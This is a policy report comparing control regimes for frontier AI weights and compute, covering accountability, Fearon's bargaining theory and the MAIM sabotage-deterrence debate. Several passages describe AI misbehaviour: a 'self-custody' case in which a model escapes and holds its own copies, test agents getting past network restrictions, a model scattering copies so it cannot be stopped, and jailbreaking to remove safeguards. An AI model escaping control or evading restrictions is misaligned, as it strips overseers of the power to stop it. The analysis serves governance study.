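# Who should hold frontier AI models and the computers they run on: a comparison of control regimes

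## What there is to control, and how to compare who controls it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with strong rivals in China. The model is a very large file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto many specialised chips. Whoever has both the file and the chips can use the model to write software, find security holes or do research, and can refuse the same service to everyone else. People disagree about who that should be. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wanted it out of private hands. Adam Thierer opposed this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major technological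 revolution has brought calls for central management or even state ownership.

"Nationalization" is too broad a term to settle that argument. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in a policy journal, divides it into custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights, with formal seizure of a company only at the far end of a range of measures. A government can have one of these powers without the others. For example, it can read a model's safety tests without having a copy to run, or delay the release of a model whose files are on a company's servers. Companies and groups of states can also hold some of these powers without the rest, so a comparison has to start by considering each power separately.

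### Weights, chips and the off switch

Training a model means adjusting an enormous collection of numbers called weights. *Beyond the binary*, a guide from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines them as the numerical parameters that determine how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. The weights hold the results of training, so anyone with a copy can use or alter the model without having to train it. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was setting up new computing systems in late 2026 to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Custody is the practical power to copy, run, move, alter or delete a model's weights, regardless of who legally owns them.

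Model weights need computer hardware to run. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, distinguish the model, meaning components such as code and weights, from the system, which adds infrastructure such as chips and a user interface. The compute host is the party that owns or operates the chips and the data centre. Kembery and colleagues also describe access by who has it (staff, auditors, governments, the public), what they may do (sample outputs, inspect, retrain, modify) and which part of the model they may do it to. They warn against ranking access on a single scale from closed to open, because a given kind of access can matter a lot for one use and hardly at all for another.

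Owning a model, holding a copy of it and being able to switch it off are different powers, and a party can have one without another. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports talk of OpenAI giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and recommends that any such stake sit in a ring-fenced fund with its votes capped or suspended and no power to direct what models produce. A government with a stake on those terms would own part of a developer but could not, as a shareholder, run or stop its model. A cloud company may hold a working copy of a model on its machines without owning it. A court may be able to order that a model be stopped without owning it or holding a copy.

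There are also two ways to switch a model off. Halting the chips stops the service, but the weights stay on a disk and somebody can run them again later, possibly elsewhere. Deleting every copy of the weights ends the model. Persistence, meaning whether the weights continue to exist and who may delete or restore them, should therefore be listed separately. A control regime allocates four things: the weights, the compute, disclosure (what outsiders are entitled to learn) and persistence.

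### One model on a rented cloud

An ordinary commercial arrangement already divides these four among different parties. Some developers sell their models through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models for paying customers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model to AWS, which then makes its own full copy of the developer's software for training the model and for inference (running the trained model). AWS puts this copy in a deployment account, with one account per developer in each AWS region. AWS owns and operates all of these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. The developer still has its own weights, but it cannot reach the copy that serves Bedrock customers.

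A developer may know a good deal or very little about what people do with its model on Amazon Bedrock, depending on a contract term that the public has no part in setting. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that AWS neither stores what customers send and receive nor passes it to the developers. AWS's *Data retention* is less categorical. It states that retention varies by model, that AWS may keep data for safety and abuse prevention, and that certain models are available only to customers who accept a mode that shares their data with the developer.

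The customer has the least control. With a proprietary API, an interface that sends requests to a model without handing over its weights, the customer controls the prompt, the context and any guardrails around the call, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The customer does not control the weights, the training data, the updates, the provider's logs or how long the model stays available. Thoughtworks' *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* notes that one frontier provider will shut down two model families in January 2027, and businesses built on them will have only the retirement terms they negotiated. The state has power over all three parties and can interrupt the arrangement, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

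### Six regimes

Most proposals come down to six allocations. The table gives each in its plain form; real arrangements mix them.

| Regime | Weights | Compute | What outsiders learn | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer custody | Developer | Developer or a cloud company | What the developer chooses, within the law | Developer decides |
| Supervised custody | Developer | Developer or a cloud company | What the state requires | Developer decides, subject to state orders |
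| State custody | Government or national project | Government or its contractors | What the government releases | Government decides |
| Joint custody | Common body of several states | Common body, or licensed hosts in member states | What the members agree | Common body decides |
| Open weights | Anyone with a download | Each user's own or rented chips | What the publisher documents; little about use | No one can end it |
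| Self-custody | The model | The model | No one can compel disclosure | No outsider decides |

Developer custody is the norm for the leading American models. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) gives the case for it: a developer often knows more than anyone downstream about its evaluations, training and internal capability thresholds, and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. The paper also identifies a drawback, which is that developer custody concentrates control. The company that knows the model best lacks the full context of how other people use it.

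Under supervised custody, the developer keeps the weights, but a state can delay, restrict or stop their use. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the US government to have a version of this power, which would let it temporarily halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. China has a more extensive version, which the Cairo Review essay calls "state steering": model registration, data rules, security reviews and the allocation of computing power give Beijing leverage over private firms without taking ownership of them. The same essay expects US control to increase in steps, from reporting duties, to permission for particular deployments, to classified work inside the defence and intelligence agencies. Outright seizure would come only in a crisis or if all the earlier steps failed.

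Under state custody, a government or a single national project holds the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed infrastructure for something close to this to the White House in October 2025, with a design that would let the government operate frontier AI outside the constraints of the big commercial clouds. The paper also notes that a conflict like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude does not arise when the government controls the weights. That is correct, but it is because there is no longer a separate party able to refuse those uses.

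Under joint custody, several states act through a common body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would jointly buy a world-leading cluster and train a frontier model on it. Users in member states would reach the model through a central API, or the partnership would transfer the model to a licensed entity in each state. With a central API, the common body can cut a member off. Once copies have been transferred, each member has one within reach, and the regime is nearer to several state custodies. Sharing only the cluster would achieve even less. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that pooling compute redistributes only effort, not power, if somebody then takes exclusive control of the trained model's weights.

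With open weights, anyone can download the model file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that nobody can recall it afterwards, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the safeguards fail). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the remaining leverage lies at chokepoints elsewhere in the supply chain. A downloader gets only that model, not the means of making the next one, and still needs chips.

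Self-custody is the limiting case, in which a model controls its own copies and computing power. A model could gain that control by escaping, or people could grant it, though they may not do so in a single decision that anybody remembers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", for instance through standing instructions that software agents keep following long after the person who gave them has moved on.

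Split control can be added to these regimes so that no single party can run, release or delete a model. A developer and a regulator might each hold a key, as might two ministries or five allied states. Once the weights are published, it is too late to lock them this way, though locking the chips remains conceivable.

### Four outcomes, and how to observe them

Writers on AI use "survival" for the survival of people, of states and of the model itself, and these can conflict. For people, it means that no AI catastrophe kills them in great numbers. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the evidence consists of near misses and expert judgement. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether models pursue the goals their makers intended, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten per cent. For rival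 states, survival means that none of them uses AI to disarm or subjugate another. The test is whether a state keeps its independence, and the means to defend it, after a competitor gains the lead in AI. A model's survival is the simplest to check, since it needs only a complete copy and somewhere to run it. Publishing the weights makes the model's survival nearly certain. Kembery and colleagues consider this a danger to people, because one bad release decision anywhere creates risk everywhere, indefinitely.

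Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional relation in which a forum can hold an actor to account. This report uses the second sense because it needs a definition that an observer can apply. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens breaks the mechanism into seven elements: (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

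Several details of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for AI companies. Consequences need only be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament punishes it. A forum's veto counts as a consequence. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. Prior consultation does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct.

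A developer that posts a two-hundred-page safety report has been transparent, but whether it is accountable depends on who may question it and what can follow. In December 2026 the signatories to a voluntary accord between the White House and several AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord therefore has an actor, an account and two possible forums, one of them inside the company, but a consequence still has to be identified. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require evidence: a named decision-owner, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested stop "a claim, not a fact".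 Open weights fit Bovens's scheme awkwardly, because the publisher can answer for the release but the thousands of users who decide what happens next have no common forum.

Bargaining power depends largely on a party's outside option, meaning what it gets if talks fail. One side's gain is another's loss, so a regime's entry has to name who gains leverage over whom rather than grade the regime high or low overall. Open models strengthen customers against closed developers, especially when the quality gap is short. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that puts the gap at just over four months. Developers and their hosts have leverage over each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate from The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August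 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and commitments of that size plausibly make it hard for either side to walk away. States can gain leverage in one relationship and lose it in another. According to the Cairo Review essay, each new power Washington gains over American developers makes Chinese open models more attractive to foreign users who want access that no US official can interrupt.

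Outsiders' ability to intervene can be measured by time to stop, breadth of side effects, reversibility and legal authority. Time to stop should be counted from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed halt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in its internal tests had been getting past network restrictions. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Counting from the decision to act would miss those weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues also call on companies to publish their time to build and time to check side by side.

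Breadth is how far the harm from an action spreads beyond its target. Revoking one customer's access affects only that customer, while cutting power to a data centre also shuts down the systems of any hospital or bank that rents space there. Reversibility ranges from a pause, which is easy to undo, through the destruction of chips, to the deletion of the last copy of a model. Legal authority covers which law, contract or treaty permits the action and whom it binds. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They say independent evaluators can currently examine systems and give warnings, but cannot stop anything.

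### Easy to stop, easy to seize

Outsiders can stop a model quickly when its weights are in one known place, on chips that one host controls, under managers who will obey a lawful order. The central tension in comparing control regimes is that each of these features would also help a thief, a coercive government or a rival state planning sabotage. At the other extreme, open weights leave nothing to seize, and no one can stop every copy.

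The problem remains if the emergency stop acts on the hardware instead of the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because files spread instantly. It would put controls on chips instead, since chips are physical and can be traced. The paper concedes that governments could use chip-level controls for censorship or political repression. It therefore calls for approval by a multilateral quorum before anyone activates them, logs of every action, independent audits by civil society, and sunset clauses that force periodic reauthorisation. The quorum in particular would delay an emergency stop, which has to be fast.

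When several parties share control of a model, requiring more of them to agree before it can run makes it harder to seize but easier to block. Suppose *n* parties each hold one key, and any *k* of them together can run the model. An attacker needs *k* keys to use it, while blocking it takes only *n* − *k* + 1 withheld keys. With five keys and a threshold of three, using the model and blocking it each take three keys. If the threshold rises to five, an attacker needs every key, but any single holder can shut the model down for everybody. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so each extra key needed to seize the model means one fewer needed to block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the rule at rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. Launch controllers share an aim, but rival states could use the same veto for extortion. Requiring a quorum to stop the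 model, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends, makes the power to stop it harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency. All of this assumes that no copy exists outside the scheme and that nobody can bypass the keys.

Ties close enough to let a state easily stop a developer can also compromise the state's oversight of it. Kalash worries that a government with shares in an AI company will investigate it less aggressively and hesitate to break it up. Kalash also doubts that one government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless those roles are strictly separated.

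### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has run the same frontier model under two control regimes and compared the results. Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that, for lack of data, work on access to models rested mostly on theoretical risks and benefits. There is more evidence now, but it is of different kinds. Bargaining theory can show that a state which expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may have reason to strike first, but not that any actual government expects this. Precedents are real events, but they involve other technologies. Rosenbacke and colleagues coded fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is useful evidence about how institutions start, but much weaker evidence about whether one could contain a frontier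 model. Simulated crises show how people reason when they are playing a role and face no risk themselves.

Technical tests can establish that a lock or a stop works against a given attacker, but not whether anyone would be willing to use it. Evidence on that has to come from real cases, which are few, recent and partly secret. Many details of the Fable 5 restriction, for example, remain classified or disputed. Statutes specify what an official may order. Incident records add what companies disclosed, but omit whatever no one noticed or reported. Released models provide solid evidence of how copies spread and how safeguards are removed, but only for models that somebody judged safe or profitable enough to publish. Experiments on how models respond to the threat of shutdown can isolate a cause, but in a setting that the experimenters built. Published comparisons of whole regimes combine these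 kinds of evidence, and their rankings depend heavily on how the scorer weighs one outcome against another.

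## Theory: bargaining, broken promises and the reason to strike first

War harms both sides, so two governments that reason well should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. Other scholars had blamed irrational leaders, or leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens suffer the harm. Fearon examined whether war could break out even without such leaders. The same question applies to AI, because a state that fears a rival's project could offer a deal on limits and avoid the expense and danger of sabotage.

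### The deal that should exist

In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split 100 dollars, or they can fight over it. Fighting costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the full 100. Each player's outside option, the expected value of fighting, is therefore 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars, and neither should accept less. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both players than fighting, because they can share the 40 dollars that fighting would cost them.

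The general version sets the whole stake at 1. State A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. Both states prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range is *a* + *b* wide, so a deal is possible whenever fighting reduces either state's payoff. Fearon assumes that neither state enjoys gambling and that the two can divide the stake.

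States can bargain even over a prize that looks indivisible, as dominance through AI may. Fearon points out that they can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots, as mafia families have done with construction contracts. Making the loser honour the draw is harder. Powell (2006) therefore argues that analysts should treat indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, not as a separate cause of war.

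One of the two explanations for war that Fearon's analysis leaves is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. If both players in the example were certain of winning, each would value a fight at 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars could satisfy both. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, but it cannot simply announce them. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have persuaded Russia of the quality of its forces by describing them, and explaining its plan would have spoiled the plan. Fearon also proves that in a simple game with one take-it-or-leave-it demand, adding a round of announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

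AI developers are in much the same position as Japan was. A developer can say that its model cannot yet do research on its own whether or not this is true, so a suspicious rival learns little from the statement. A demonstration detailed enough to convince the rival might also help it copy the model or work out where to attack.

### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Fearon's other explanation applies even when both sides know everything. Suppose that from tomorrow one player will win nine fights in ten. Its outside option will rise to 70 dollars and its opponent's will fall to minus 10. They could still make a deal tomorrow, but the weaker player could expect 30 dollars at most and perhaps nothing. Today it can still get 30 by fighting. The rising player would like to promise an even split for good, since a fight today would leave it with 30 dollars instead of 50, but nobody can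 make it keep that promise tomorrow.

In the formal model, the states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on, *b* is B's one-time cost of war, and *δ* is the weight each state gives to a period relative to the one before it. B does best to attack now if *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)². If, for example, *p*₁ = 0.5, *δ* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, attacking is worth 4.5 to B. When A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.55, peace is worth up to 4.6 to B, so B stays at peace. If it is about to rise to 0.9 instead, the best peace that A can credibly offer is worth only 1.45, so B attacks. The risk of war depends on how much A's chance rises in one period, which is why a sudden jump in AI capability worries strategists more than a steady climb to the same level.

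In Fearon's account, a declining state such as B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may do so even if it expects no invasion and does not doubt A's character. An assurance that the leading AI power will never attack anyone therefore does not remove the main worry. Fearon is cautious about how much this explains. He thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them more willing to run risks but did not cause the war by itself.

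Political scientists call this preventive war and reserve "preemptive" for cases where striking first improves the odds of winning. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. Here, preemptive intervention means any action by an outsider to stop or disable an AI project before the feared harm occurs, whether by legal order, withdrawal of computing power, sabotage or force.

Fearon allows that the rising state could escape this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. A leading AI state could cap its computing power or share a model with its rival. But whatever it hands over is also a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon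 adds that concessions run into this difficulty only if the smallest possible transfer shifts the military odds by a large step. The owner of a model can ration access through an interface in small amounts, but can also cut it off. A complete copy of the weights is much harder to take back, but handing one over would be a very large step.

The problem of broken promises is worst between states because no higher authority can enforce their agreements. A developer and its cloud host also have alternatives to their deal, but a court can enforce their contract. A developer's deal with its own government is less secure, since the government can change the law that protects the deal. No court would currently enforce a promise made to an AI system.

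In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it got far ahead, could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy another state. They define such an advantage as the ability to get one's way in every field indefinitely. A public pledge works by putting the promiser's reputation at stake, but the gains from breaking this pledge could far exceed any loss of reputation. Intentions can also change, because governments change and because overwhelming power may itself alter what leaders want. Patell and Guest conclude that making restraint credible is very hard if the advantage is certain. It becomes easier if adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would last. In that case, reassurance only has to bring their fear below the level at which they would risk a war.

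### MAIM, step by step

A state that cannot rely on promises may look for a way to disable the other side's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter each other by threatening to do this. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

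The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals, and even allies would have reason for alarm, because the developer is most likely to lose control during a recursion.

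The next premise is that states can disrupt a rival's bid for dominance. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply chain for the best chips for months or years. Any state that sees a rival making a bid can therefore threaten to wreck it. Because each side expects this, each has a reason not to make one.

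The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons to escalate gradually. The target has a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether a milder measure is enough.

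Several measures are supposed to keep the arrangement stable. States would explain in advance which activities would bring which response, tie their threats to specific security interests, and keep discussing where the red lines are. They would allow some checking of each other's projects, for example by verifying where chips are and letting AI tools help inspect data centres. They would also avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that others could read as a drastic escalation. This last measure matters most for custody, because governments would have to leave their most valuable computers vulnerable to sabotage by a rival.

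*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM mainly as a description of where states are heading and denies that it advocates attacks, but it also recommends ways to maintain the arrangement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like MAIM may be the default, and adds that it is stable only if both sides have enough visibility and capacity for sabotage. If only one side has both, the other cannot deter it.

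### When intervention pays

A simple inequality shows which parts of the argument matter. Let *π* be the rival's estimate of the probability that a project is about to bring its owner dominance, and *L* the loss to the rival if it does. If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is *π* × *L*. If it intervenes, it stops the project with probability *s*, which reduces the expected loss to *π* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. It also pays *K*, the cost of intervening, including any retaliation. Intervention is the better choice when

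*π* × *s* × *L* > *K*.

With illustrative values of *π* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *K* = 8, the left side is 10, which is greater than *K*, so the rival has a reason to strike. The *K* of 8 could stand for an eight percent chance of starting a war as bad as the domination the rival fears. The break-even probability is 8 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 16 percent. Raising its estimate of the danger from 15 to 17 percent would therefore move a government from waiting to striking, although no intelligence service can estimate the danger that precisely. If leaders come to see the loss as ten times worse, the break-even probability falls to 1.6 percent.

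If the developer then gives verified evidence about its project and *π* drops to 0.05, the left side falls to 2.5 and the reason to strike disappears. If the developer instead scatters copies of the model across many sites, so that *s* drops to 0.1, the left side falls to 2 and the reason to strike again disappears. But the dispersal that protects the project from enemies also makes an accident harder to stop. If the model begins to act against its developer's wishes, nine in ten attempts to stop it will fail.

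Disclosure can also increase a rival's fears, because evidence can reassure only if it could have come out the other way. If the initial estimate of 0.2 was sound and inspection lowers it to 0.05 in four cases out of five, the estimate must rise to 0.8 in the fifth. The left side is then 40, and the rival has a far stronger reason to act than before. Inspection spares the harmless projects and exposes the dangerous ones. It lowers the average danger only if the rival's fears were exaggerated or if developers who expect inspection change what they do.

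In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could stabilize relations between states by bringing clarity. In terms of the inequality, that depends on when the clarity comes. It helps if rivals learn that nobody is about to dominate, but it comes too late if one of them already does.

### How custody changes the sums

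Each control regime changes *π*, *s* and *K* differently. The entries below follow from the reasoning so far, and nobody has measured them.

| Regime | *π*: how close dominance looks | *s*: chance that intervention works | *K*: cost of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer custody | Rivals guess from what the company publishes | High while the work needs a few large, poorly guarded sites | High, since the attack falls on another state's territory |
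| Supervised custody | Falls if the state passes on verified tests; rises if rivals suspect military use | High if the supervising state agrees to order a halt | Low for a diplomatic request, high for sabotage |
| State custody | Highest, given secrecy and military control | Falls as the government hardens the sites | Highest, since the target is a government programme |
| Joint custody | Low for members who can look inside; may be high for excluded states | High for members who hold a key; uncertain for others | High for outsiders, who would be attacking several states |
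| Open weights | Low for the published model; unchanged for an unpublished successor | Close to zero once copies spread | Prohibitive for a full recall |
| Self-custody | The fear is loss of control, which threatens every state | Low if the model has scattered its copies | Lower if governments agree on the danger |

Leaving a model in private hands may calm rivals less than one would expect. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that reasons this way will see little difference between developer custody and state custody, whoever legally owns the weights.

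Guarding the weights better can also make an attack more tempting. A defender of MAIM, replying to critics, counted theft of the weights as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft costs far less than bombing a data centre and carries less risk of war. Developers have good reasons to make theft impossible, including keeping the model away from criminals, but doing so removes the cheapest way for a frightened state to catch up and leaves it with more violent ones.

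The letter *s* covers both the chance that a hostile state can wreck the project and the chance that someone with lawful authority can halt it. Designers of a regime may be able to separate the two. A project with strong defences and a working shared off switch would have a low value for the first and a high value for the second. Open weights lower both. A government programme that answers to nobody outside can still halt itself, but the rest of the world can stop it only through hostile action.

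### Red lines that nobody can see

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The other side believes it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes it is willing to.
6. The threat outweighs what the other side would gain.
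7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI regards the red lines as MAIM's main weakness. Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research as an example of a line, but it comes so late that it leaves little margin for error. Developers also approach it gradually, as each model speeds up research a little. After training, better tools and further tuning can make a model more capable in ways its developers do not foresee. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. MIRI also considers the argument circular, because a state is supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

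Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. If those projections prove wrong, the same inspection arrangements could support earlier red lines with wider margins. As for the circle, they expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and move on to agreed verification. That is a fair answer as long as spying works, but it gets weaker as laboratories become more secure, and state custody would probably make them secure sooner.

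The two sides are closer on early red lines than the exchange suggests. MIRI proposes moving the line back to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are far easier to observe. But MIRI wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring only the destabilising projects.

MIRI also doubts that *s* is high. Developers save their work during training and can go back to the last good copy after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. Sabotage would then only delay a project, and the attacker would incur *K* again each time the project recovered. A delay is enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope that MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years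 while states build something more verifiable. They and MIRI disagree about whether *K* is low enough for the attacker to repeat the sabotage, which depends mostly on how the victim reacts.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch crosses a clear line, others can see it coming, and they know who fired. The victim can still retaliate, and its retaliation will almost certainly succeed. Weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three. No moment in AI development resembles a launch, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

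Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly where the line is, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example is weak support, because an attack on a power grid is a single act that a government must decide to take. Training a slightly better model is routine business for several companies, and the government being deterred may not know that a line is near.

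They are more convincing when they say that critics apply the wrong standard. MAD works through retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it, whereas MAIM works by disabling the project, which doesn't depend on anyone knowing who did it. But attribution still matters for *K*. A state that expects to stay anonymous faces a smaller cost and will strike sooner, and a third country could attack and leave China or the United States to take the blame.

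Wildeford and Delaney's strongest point also concerns *K*. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could lead to nuclear war. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence, which would lower *K*. Until then, the threat is least believable on the upper rungs of the ladder, which are also the most likely to stop a determined project.

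Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identified another gap in the analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD). According to the passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, whereas under MAD a government that does not launch keeps its cities. If giving in means losing the programme anyway, a state does better to continue even with only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding sabotage, so the threat does not deter it.

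Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined racer. The racer has to spend money on defences, and everyone else can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They would also aim the threats at the riskiest methods, especially recursion, so that a state could comply and keep the rest of its AI industry. This last argument answers the objection, since a state would then lose much less by complying than by being sabotaged. But it works only if outsiders can tell recursion from ordinary research, so MIRI's complaint about monitoring still applies.

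### Vulnerable or resilient

Critics of MAIM at the American research organisation RAND have since proposed making sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an idea they draw from measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. An AI ecosystem that can absorb an attack has a low *s* in the inequality, whereas MAIM depends on *s* staying high.

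Both positions make sense once a project has reached its final state, but getting there is dangerous. A rival that puts *π* at 0.15 has no reason to strike yet. If *s* will stay at 0.5, the rival can wait, because if it learns next year that the danger is certain, intervening will still be worth 50 against a cost of 8. But if the other side is about to harden its sites and bring *s* down to 0.1, intervening next year will be worth only 10. Waiting has then lost most of its value, and the rival may decide to act while it still can. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, except that the other side's new strength comes from protection against sabotage.

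Hardening a project also changes how rivals can intervene. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. A partly hardened project may therefore be worse than either an unprotected or a fully hardened one, because rivals who wanted to stop it would have only violent measures left.

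### Formal models of the race

Recent formal work supports parts of this reasoning and contradicts others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In the nuclear case, a state strikes first only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) ÷ *q*, where *q* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is a fixed cost. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. With *q* = 0.5 and *I* = 1, for example, raising *D* from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 12 to 102.

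In the paper's AGI race, the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, drops out of the threshold. Holding back does not make the catastrophe less likely, so a state expects the same loss whether it deploys its system or waits. Warning governments that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought would therefore not change their decision.

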